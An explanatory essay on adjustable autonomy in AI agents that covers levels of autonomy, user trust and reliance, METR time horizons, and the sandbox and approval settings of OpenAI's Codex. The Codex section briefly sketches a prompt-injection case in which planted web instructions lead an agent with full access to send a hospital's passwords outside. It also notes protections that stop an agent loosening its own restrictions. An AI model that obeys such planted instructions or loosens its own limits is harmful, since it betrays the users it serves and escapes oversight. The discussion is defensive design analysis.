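# Adjustable autonomy in AI products: matching what an AI may do alone to how far its users trust it

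## What autonomy, control and trust mean in an AI product

Adjustable autonomy means building AI products so that people can raise, lower and check how much the product does on its own. The need for it came with AI agents, which not only answer questions but also edit files, send messages and move money. People differ in how much of this they will hand over, often for good reasons, and the systems change every few months, so a designer cannot choose one level of independence and keep it. Much of the measured evidence comes from software engineering. That field accounted for nearly half of the tool use in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, while finance and customer service each accounted for a few per cent at most.

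### Agents and what they may do

Anthropic's working definition of an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling another company's software. The agent's model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as requests to use a tool, known as tool calls. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request.

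One example is an assistant that pays invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the assistant opens the attachment, reads the supplier, amount and bank details, looks the supplier up in the accounts and drafts a payment in the banking software. If its settings allow, it then sends the payment. Each step takes at least one tool call, but only sending the payment moves money.

Three properties of this assistant are easy to confuse. Capability is what it can do when allowed to try, such as read a smudged total correctly. Agency is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools. Autonomy is how far its designers built it to act without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on agent design, separates autonomy from the other two and treats it as a decision that developers make, with levels ranging from the user operating the agent to the user only observing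 it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has almost no agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its sums.

A designer can therefore make the invoice assistant safer in two ways. Removing the tool that sends payments reduces the assistant's agency, because it can then only draft. Keeping the tool but requiring a person's consent before each use reduces its autonomy. The second way keeps the money as safe as the first only if the person reads what they consent to, which is a lot to assume.

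Control is the user's power over what the AI does. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats the power to review and the power to intervene as inseparable, since seeing an error is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. In one of his examples, which is close to the invoice case, an AI component in a warehouse system decides to reorder goods, and a person must be able to review the order and change its quantity or timing before it goes any further. Herrmann does not conclude that people should watch everything, and he argues that if users have to step in repeatedly, the organisation would do better to reconfigure or replace the system.

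### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Researchers studied trust in machines long before language models, mostly with autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that work and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent may be a machine or another person. Reliance is the act of leaving the job to the machine.

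Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, by placing them in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape the user's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often don't. A bookkeeper may trust the invoice assistant completely and still type a payment herself because opening the assistant would take longer. A clerk with a long queue may distrust it and use it anyway. Product logs record only behaviour, so they can't show on their own whether users trust the system. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out a similar problem in research, where studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance use largely the same measures, such as how often a user follows the system's advice, although the ideas differ.

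Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limits, adds that the relevant capability is how well the system performs under the users' own operating conditions. Good average performance on other people's invoices is therefore weak evidence that users should trust the system with their own.

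Lee and See also describe how finely trust can follow capability, and their distinctions carry over well to the invoice assistant:

- Resolution is how much trust moves when capability moves. If a new model makes a tenth of the old one's errors and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor.
- Functional specificity is whether trust differs between functions. A user might rightly trust the assistant to read totals and distrust it to notice that a supplier's bank details have changed.
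- Temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes over time, such as a bad week after a large supplier redesigns its invoices.

Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They cite evidence from human relationships that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust that includes an understanding of motives. Past performance can be an unusually weak basis for trusting an AI product, because a user's year of experience may be with a model that the vendor has since replaced.

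*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, notes that most trust research covers systems that recommend or inform. Users of those systems judge whether the output is correct, but an agent's users must also judge whether it should have acted at all. The assistant can copy an invoice correctly and still do damage by paying it, if the owner already paid the same bill by card last week.

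### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means trusting a system beyond what it can do, which lets mistakes through. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust means trusting a system less than its abilities justify. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains the controllers could have brought. Herrmann adds that under-trust causes a less visible problem, needless checking, where people keep using the tool but redo much of its work.

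The consequences of an error depend on who makes it. Suppose three users have the same invoice assistant: a sole trader who is new to AI, an experienced bookkeeper with a dozen clients, and the finance department of a hospital. The volumes below are invented round numbers, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| User | Payments a month | Wrong payments a month if 98% are right | Time to answer one half-minute question per payment |
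|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trader | 20 | 0.4 | 10 minutes |
| Bookkeeper | 500 | 10 | about 4 hours |
| Hospital finance department | 8,000 | 160 | about 67 hours |

The sole trader will see a wrong payment only every two or three months, but a single one could empty the account she needs for next week's materials, and nobody else is there to catch it. Ten minutes of questions would take little of her time. But a newcomer may not know how to answer them, and if the assistant keeps interrupting her work with questions she finds obscure, she will probably go back to doing the invoices by hand in the evening.

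The bookkeeper can spot a wrong account number at a glance. She risks losing her clients' money and then the clients. Constant questions use up the time she bought the product to save. One question per payment takes her four hours a month, and three take twelve or more, by which point she might as well enter the payments herself.

A single error is unlikely to threaten the hospital's solvency, though a fraudulent invoice can be very large, and the department has to explain its errors to auditors. It also has defences that the other two lack, such as a rule that whoever enters a payment may not release it. Answering constant questions takes one clerk most of two working weeks each month, and suppliers of drugs and dressings are paid late because payments wait until the clerk gets to them.

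No single setting suits all three. The sole trader needs a product that asks her few questions and limits how much can go wrong without her. The bookkeeper can safely take on more, provided the product shows her what she needs to see. At the hospital, the clerk using the product has only partial control over the setting.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of agent capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon does not show that every shorter task can be delegated, though it is easy to misread that way.

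METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each takes. It then runs an agent several times on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length, measured by the time people take. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

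*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate, and notes that useful work may require 80%, 99% or far more. The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%, so cutting task length by a factor of four raised the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, these two results imply that the odds are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task length. On that curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds.

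The 36-second figure is not a sound basis for planning, because it extrapolates beyond the data. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The same author warns that jobs where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Payments look like such a job, and even at 98% the hospital in the table would still have 160 wrong payments a month.

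A 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart would know what to delegate, but the average doesn't identify them. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. A METR researcher estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks, so an invoice assistant that has to click through accounting screens can probably be trusted only with much shorter tasks than a coding agent can.

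METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it is broadly consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

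### Capability and reliability

A product needs reliability, which is different from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, a set of general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Giving consistent failure a high score makes sense for measuring trust, because a user can learn to avoid a task that always fails but can learn very little from one that fails at random.

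Over the two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. On the customer-service desk, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, the same kind of error as a wrong invoice payment. The exact rates are uncertain because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and relied on an AI judge to find the violations. Their practical conclusion still seems sound. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when its output takes effect directly.

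### Why the transition is long

The capabilities that agents need before users can hand work over to them are improving at very different speeds, which makes it difficult to simply wait until agents are good enough. Time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. Evidence from Rabanser and colleagues suggests that reliability has improved much more slowly.

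People form expectations of an AI system from their first dealings with it and revise them cautiously, according to earlier work reviewed in *Assistant or Actor?*. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unattended work in its coding agent grew smoothly across model releases, without the jumps one would expect if the growth depended on capability alone. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. That may be right for code, but Anthropic sells the agent, and part of its case is a comparison with METR's horizon, which it concedes comes from an idealised setting where mistakes have no consequences. Some of the overhang could be ordinary prudence among users who would have to fix the agent's mistakes.

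Law and organisational procedure are slower still. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Such institutions take decades to build, and an invoice agent has none as well established. A hospital has to go through managers and auditors to change even an ordinary rule about who may release a payment. Meanwhile, between early February and mid-April 2026, METR added three successive OpenAI models to its results page: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A finance department that reviews its payment rules once a year would not have written them with any of these models in mind.

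## Levels of autonomy and the settings that produce them

A finance department needs a way to describe how much its invoice assistant does alone before it can change that amount. Engineers have ranked machines by their independence for almost fifty years, and many AI products still offer users a choice of ranks. Developers have to turn each rank into particular settings, such as which tools the agent has and when it must stop.

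### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Operators on the surface had to work a mechanical arm through murky water and with delayed signals, so it made sense to let a computer handle short parts of the job. An example program from the same laboratory made the arm turn a nut, tug at it and keep turning until it came free, then returned control to the operator.

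At level 1 of the scale, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before going ahead. From level 7 it acts without waiting. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only when asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

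Levels 5 and 6 look almost the same on a screen, but they differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. If the bookkeeper falls ill for a week, an invoice assistant at level 5 makes no payments, while one at level 6 makes them all. The scale shows differences like this well, but it is less good at describing how the person and the computer work together, because a number from 1 to 10 does not show whether they are sharing control or trading it. The same researchers distinguished sharing, where both work on one task at the same time, from trading, where one hands the whole task to the other.

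The scale mostly covers choosing and acting, but a lot of work comes before either. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. An invoice assistant might collect and read every bill without help, suggest a payment date and leave a person to send the payment.

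Thinking in stages also exposes errors that a hospital cannot catch by approving every payment at the end. If the assistant misfiles an email containing a bill, the bill never enters the queue and nobody sees a request to pay it. If the assistant wrongly accepts a supplier's new account number during analysis, the clerk at the end sees a payment that looks already checked.

Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed choosing levels mainly by their effect on people, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The hospital's clerk, for example, used to type payments and now reviews ones the assistant has prepared, which is duller and in some ways harder.

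### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role rather than the machine's. It illustrates them with a research agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level. Only the way its developers involve the user changes.

| Role of the user | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent stops | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
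| Operator | The user | The user, while the agent does small jobs on request | After each small job | Full control of the task |
| Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Often, to discuss progress or obstacles | Editing the plan and the work, and taking over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | The agent | To ask for knowledge or preferences, and at obstacles | Pausing the agent and requesting changes, often with no direct way to take over |
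| Approver | The agent | The agent | At obstacles it cannot resolve and before consequential actions | Choosing in advance what needs approval, then answering |
| Observer | The agent | The agent | Never, unless someone shuts it down | Reading the log and using an emergency off-switch |

As an operator, the bookkeeper opens an invoice and asks the assistant to read the total or find the supplier's last bill. She enters the payment herself. The assistant may point out that two invoices look like duplicates, but it does nothing about them.

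As a collaborator, she gets a draft plan for the month's payments and rewrites it. She pays the overseas suppliers herself because their tax treatment is awkward, and gives the assistant the electricity and phone bills. Both work through a shared list. If she sees the assistant charging a bill to the wrong client, she can take over that payment and finish it.

As a consultant, she leaves the whole run to the assistant, which asks her questions that only she can answer, such as whether a client would rather hold on to cash or pay early for a discount. When a draft is wrong, she can tell the assistant what to change but may not be able to edit the draft herself, which becomes a problem if the assistant keeps misunderstanding her instructions. According to the essay, such agents will probably need a training period with each user to learn what that user knows and when to ask.

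As an approver, she hears from the assistant only when the bank requires a password or a payment is ready to go. She also answers narrower questions. A consultant might have to say how to treat late suppliers this month, while an approver just approves or rejects a list of payments the assistant has already chosen.

As an observer, she reads the log while the assistant pays bills as they arrive. The off-switch stops further payments but does not reverse those already made. The essay concedes that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It suggests reserving such agents for work where people demonstrably make the result worse, or for closed environments, where their actions cannot affect the outside world as paying a supplier does.

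The approver and observer levels differ less than the table suggests. According to the essay, an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. For example, a clerk who clicks yes 8,000 times a month without reading the requests has the role of approver but isn't checking what the agent does.

An agent's level is also hard to measure. The essay proposes that testers run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its level, and an outside body could use the result to certify the highest level at which the agent may run. The test doesn't separate autonomy from capability, since an agent may fail without help either because its developers made it wait for approval or because it cannot do the task.

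### The autonomy slider

Many products give the user a single control over how much the AI does alone. Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called it an autonomy slider in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk in San Francisco, and urged developers to build one. He argued for partial autonomy because a product has to work every time, while a demonstration has to work only once. He described work with AI as a loop in which the model generates and the person checks, and he advised developers to make the checking fast.

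Andrej Karpathy's main example of an autonomy slider was Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) lists four positions on Cursor's slider. Tab accepts the editor's guess at what the programmer is about to type. Command-K changes a passage of code, Command-L changes a file, and Command-I starts an agent that can work across the whole project. The programmer picks a key for each piece of work, perhaps dozens of times a day, and her choice depends more on the task than on how much she trusts AI in general.

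Moving up Cursor's slider increases how much the AI may alter, how many files it can touch and how long it works before the programmer looks. Another of Karpathy's examples, the AI search product Perplexity, has settings for search, research and deep research. All three produce something to read, so a higher setting takes more of the user's time and may leave her with a longer wrong answer, but it does not let the AI alter her work. The highest setting in one product can therefore be safer than a middle setting in another.

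A simple slider for an invoice assistant would run from reading bills to drafting payments, paying small bills and finally paying everything. The sole trader could probably find a setting that suits her. The hospital might want the assistant to read every invoice in every mailbox unattended, send no payments, and refer unusual cases to a supervisor instead of the clerk. The slider has no position for that combination, because it lets the assistant work unattended only at settings that also let it pay.

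### Codex and its three settings

Earlier versions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had one setting with three options, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). By mid-2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox* described three separate settings. The first defines the sandbox, a technical boundary around the files and networks that the agent can reach. The second determines when the agent must ask for approval, and the third determines who answers those requests.

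| Setting | What it fixes | Main values |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | What the agent can reach | Read-only: it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Workspace-write: it can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. Full access: it has no sandbox restrictions. |
| Approval policy | When it must ask | Untrusted: before any command outside a trusted set. On-request: when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Never: it does not ask. |
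| Reviewer | Who answers | User: the person at the keyboard, which is the default. Auto-review: a second AI agent. |

The operating system enforces the sandbox, and any program that Codex starts inherits the same limits. By default, commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a few places that Codex may read but not change, even inside the project folder. These include the folder for Codex's own settings, and protecting it makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions.

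Suppose a developer at the hospital asks Codex why the script that imports invoices has stopped working, sets the approval policy to "never" and goes to lunch. If she has also chosen the read-only sandbox, Codex reads the script and the error messages and reports a likely cause. It cannot edit the script or install a missing package, so the worst outcome is probably a wrong diagnosis.

With full access, Codex can install the package, rewrite the script and run it to see whether it works. If the script posts invoices to the live accounts, the test run will post them too. Full access also switches Codex's web search, by default, from a stored index that OpenAI maintains to live pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions for AI agents. If Codex obeys an instruction to send the hospital's passwords to an outside address, there is no sandbox to stop it. OpenAI advises against this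 combination.

In both cases the agent never interrupts the developer, so neither her experience nor the number of approval requests would distinguish them. Anyone judging the safety of such an agent needs to know what it can access.

Changing the reviewer, by contrast, makes the product feel different without moving the boundary. The second agent answers requests that would otherwise go to the user, but actions inside the sandbox run without review either way. In an illustrative snapshot of its own use, OpenAI counted 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox and 720 that needed review. The proportions vary with the work, but in this snapshot the sandbox spares the user far more questions than the reviewer does.

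The three settings do not specify how long an approval lasts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A user who picks the longer option to get rid of a prompt lets the agent do more without asking for the rest of the session, though her settings page does not change.

Only part of this applies to other products. Most of Codex's work happens in files on one computer, where the operating system can enforce a limit whatever the model tries to do. A payment takes effect at the bank, so the bank would have to enforce an equivalent limit, through a spending cap or a list of permitted payees. Codex has the same problem when it uses outside services. It always requires approval for a tool call labeled as destructive, but the label comes from the tool, so a payment tool whose label is missing or wrong could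 get too little scrutiny.

### Tactics for changing autonomy and agency

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make a similar separation for government offices and other regulated settings. They use the five user roles as their scale of autonomy and add five levels of agency. At the lowest level, an agent only reasons about text it is given. The higher levels are, in order, using safe internal tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo. Payments are at the highest level regardless of who approves them, because approval does not make them easier to undo.

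Safin and Balta argue that designers should not set the two scales independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to reach. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can reasonably run unattended. An agent that updates official records can be useful if an official triggers each step. An agent that completes a whole procurement by itself, committing records as it goes, would be the most valuable of the three, but they consider it the hardest to deploy.

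They describe six tactics for moving a product along these scales, including checkpoints, escalations and delegation. A checkpoint is a fixed stop, such as a review before any payment leaves, and it happens every time, however good the agent's work looks. An escalation is a stop the agent starts itself, for instance when an invoice total does not match the order. Both reduce autonomy. Delegation raises it by giving a second agent a job that a person used to do, such as matching invoices to orders, but this makes errors harder to trace.

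Checkpoints make reviewers spend time on invoices that have no problems. Escalation takes less of their time, but it works only if the agent can recognize when it can't handle a case reliably. An agent that is fully confident a forged invoice is genuine will not escalate it, and forgers have a strong incentive to make their invoices look ordinary.

The remaining tactics change agency. Tool provisioning means adding or removing whole tools. Tool fencing restricts what a tool accepts. A payment tool, for example, might accept only suppliers already in the accounts and amounts below a fixed limit. The tool itself rejects anything else, so the restrictions hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. With write staging, the agent creates a draft instead of changing the official record directly. It might create a pending payment, which anyone can discard without consequence and a separate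 step releases. The level of autonomy then depends on what triggers the release. If the bank releases pending payments automatically at midnight, the product is back at level 6 of the 1978 scale, where the system acts unless a person objects in time.

Safin and Balta's fullest example is a public body that continuously receives documents, emails and receipts. An agent works out which department should handle each item, summarises it and emails it on. With a checkpoint, an expert would confirm every email before it was sent. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers left out the checkpoint and had the agent refer an item to an expert only when confidence fell below a threshold. They also decided against write staging, partly because the person receiving a misdirected email would notice the mistake.

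That is reasonable for a parking form but less so for a medical record, because sending it to the wrong person can't be undone. Under Safin and Balta's own rule about undoing actions, the same email would then belong at a higher level of agency. They give no error rates or threshold value, so the example is more useful for reasoning about settings than as evidence that these settings worked.

### Objections to levels, and what they are still good for

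In a 2012 report on unmanned military systems, the US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department move away from levels of autonomy. It objected that a system performs many functions at once, some under close human control and others under very little, so a single level can be wrong for most of them. The four stages of 2000 had partly met this objection, but one stage can still contain very different tasks. Paying the usual electricity bill and paying a new supplier abroad both belong to the action stage, but most bookkeepers would want different rules for them.

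Another of Safin and Balta's examples, a product that matches applicants to public funding programmes, supports the Board's view. An accurate description of it needs at least two levels of autonomy. One part turns the text of each programme into eligibility rules without a person approving the individual rules. Another part shows applicants a profile of their project and lets them correct it before the search begins. Where eligibility is unclear, the product leaves the judgment to the applicant.

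Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. Some researchers also doubt that levels predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another automation specialist that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want studies to move from constrained, artificial situations to real workplace problems. For AI products, this is a reason to observe what users do rather than assume that renaming a user from approver to consultant will make her pay the kind of attention the new name implies.

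The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to placing systems on a single scale from manual to automatic, because it can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer preview the picture, change the settings and decide when to take it.

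The five user roles are open to this criticism, since each step up gives the agent more to do and the user fewer ways to intervene. The essay defines an observer as having only a log and an off-switch, but the technology does not require this. An invoice assistant could pay all routine bills unasked while the bookkeeper sets the payee list and the limits, sees payments a day ahead and cancels any she dislikes. She would do less of the work than an operator does and might well have more control over the money. The inventors of the ten levels might have partly agreed. In 1978 they expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on other human functions would grow, along with the need for better interaction between people and computers.

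Shneiderman's argument is strongest for controls that a person sets once and that then apply to every case, such as a limit or a payee list, and weaker for controls that need attention each time. The bookkeeper can cancel any of her 500 monthly payments, but she cannot study them all and still save time. She can automate more and easily keep control over the rules, but more automation still tends to reduce her control over individual payments.

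Levels remain a useful vocabulary, particularly when applied to one function at a time. An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary uses the ten-level scale this way. It treats the debate as one about which level to use, rather than whether a controller or pilot is simply in or out of the loop, and places the decision aids then appearing at air traffic controllers' desks at levels 2 to 5. A hospital could write its payment policy the same way, with the assistant at level 7 for filing invoices and level 5 for paying them, and a vendor and an auditor would both understand it.

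Named presets serve less expert users in much the same way. OpenAI still offers a Codex preset called Auto, which combines the workspace sandbox with approval on request. The sole trader probably doesn't want to choose a sandbox, a policy and a reviewer separately. She could learn what she needs to know from a preset called "drafts payments, you send them", but not from one called "medium autonomy".

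## How trust differs between users and changes with use

To choose a preset that suits a user, a designer needs to know what she says about trusting the assistant, how much she leaves to it in practice, and how often it gets her work right. These can easily conflict. Suppose the sole trader says she doesn't trust AI, but has let the invoice assistant pay every bill for three months. If it handles her invoices well, her setting is probably fine, and her stated distrust is a reason to show her more of what the assistant does. If it handles them badly, she relies on it too much, and a designer who had only asked her opinion would assume the opposite.

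The assistant's reliability on one person's work is often the hardest of these to learn. The sole trader makes about 60 payments in three months, and an assistant that gets 5% of payments wrong would still get all 60 right nearly one time in twenty. The vendor may well have replaced the model by the time the sole trader has a long enough record to judge it. The hospital makes 60 payments in under two hours, so its finance department can learn the assistant's error rate on the hospital's payments within weeks.

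### What people say about AI

Surveys are the main evidence on stated trust. The public-relations firm Edelman surveyed about 5,000 people online in five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). It counted people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale.

| Country | Trust AI, all adults | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over | Change since November 2023, in points |
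|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 88% | 86% | 86% | +9 |
| Brazil | 67% | 68% | 71% | 60% | +14 |
| Germany | 39% | 53% | 45% | 29% | +6 |
| UK | 36% | 59% | 39% | 18% | +10 |
| US | 32% | 40% | 35% | 23% | +2 |

Age is strongly related to trust in AI in Britain but hardly at all in China. Giving older users a more cautious default would therefore match their trust fairly well in Britain, but age would be little help in setting defaults in China. Even in Britain, about four in ten of the youngest group did not count as trusting AI, so a default based on age would be wrong for many people.

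Edelman also asked what people would let AI handle in the near future. Among people who trust AI, 67% would be comfortable letting it manage their finances, compared with 11% of those who distrust it. The answers for healthcare, large purchases and job searches were almost the same, with 12% to 16% of those who distrust AI comfortable. Such similar answers for very different tasks suggest that people were mostly expressing a general attitude to AI rather than judging what it could do in each case.

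People often distrust AI for reasons that have little to do with their own experience of it. Only 18% of AI users who reject its growing use have had a very bad experience with generative AI, compared with 8% of those who embrace it. Many people who rarely use AI told Edelman that they did not trust it or worried about what happens to their data. A spending cap on the invoice assistant would not reassure a user who is worried about who else can read her invoices.

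Stated trust is also a poor guide to reliance. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 58% considered the technology untrustworthy, a larger share than in an earlier study from before ChatGPT, although two-thirds now used it regularly. These percentages may cover different groups of respondents, so they should not be subtracted from one another. Still, they suggest that many people have little trust in AI but do little to check its output.

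A single trust score can also hide mixed feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal and that the same people increasingly feel both. Someone who feels both might want an assistant to do more of her work and also to show her more of what it does, which a scale from distrust to trust can't record.

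### What users of a coding agent allow

In a study of February 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked at behaviour instead. They could follow whole sessions in records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The public API, through which other companies build products on Claude, covers many more kinds of work, but there they could analyse only individual tool calls, in a sample of 998,481. Privacy rules kept them from inspecting the data by hand, so they had Claude estimate how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

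Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and the newcomers had different work.

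Users let Claude do more on its own as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking for any consent, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

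The API data showed a similar pattern across tasks. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It could not check the second explanation because the API data do not show how long anyone has been a user.

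Overall, 73% of the API calls appeared to have a person in the loop and just 0.8% appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably safety tests rather than real work. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long coding jobs with hundreds of small file edits. In contrast, if an invoice assistant made five calls per bill, one of them a payment, about 20% of its calls would be irreversible.

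### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise AI agents, but differently. A newcomer who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad one. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. As users gain experience, they let the agent run without approval more often and also interrupt it more often, which supports this argument. If they had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

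But the same two curves could appear even if no user's habits changed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 900 are occasional users who auto-approve 18% of their sessions and interrupt 4.6% of turns, and 100 are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% and interrupt 9%. The averages start at about 20% and 5%. If only the enthusiasts stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the averages rise to 40% and 9%, close to what Anthropic reported.

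Anthropic's sample makes this a serious possibility. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual and may have been comfortable with agents from the start. Comparing their first 50 sessions with their latest 50 would separate growing trust from selection, which the curves cannot do because they average over everyone who has reached a given number of sessions.

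Default settings also make it harder to tell whether trust grows with use. Claude Code asks for approval of each action until the user changes the setting, so new users start with a cautious setting however much they trust the agent. In the logs, a user who wanted auto-approval on the first day but took a month to find the setting looks the same as one whose trust grew over that month. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

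Interruptions are also an imprecise sign of supervision. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input even if the users paid no more attention than before.

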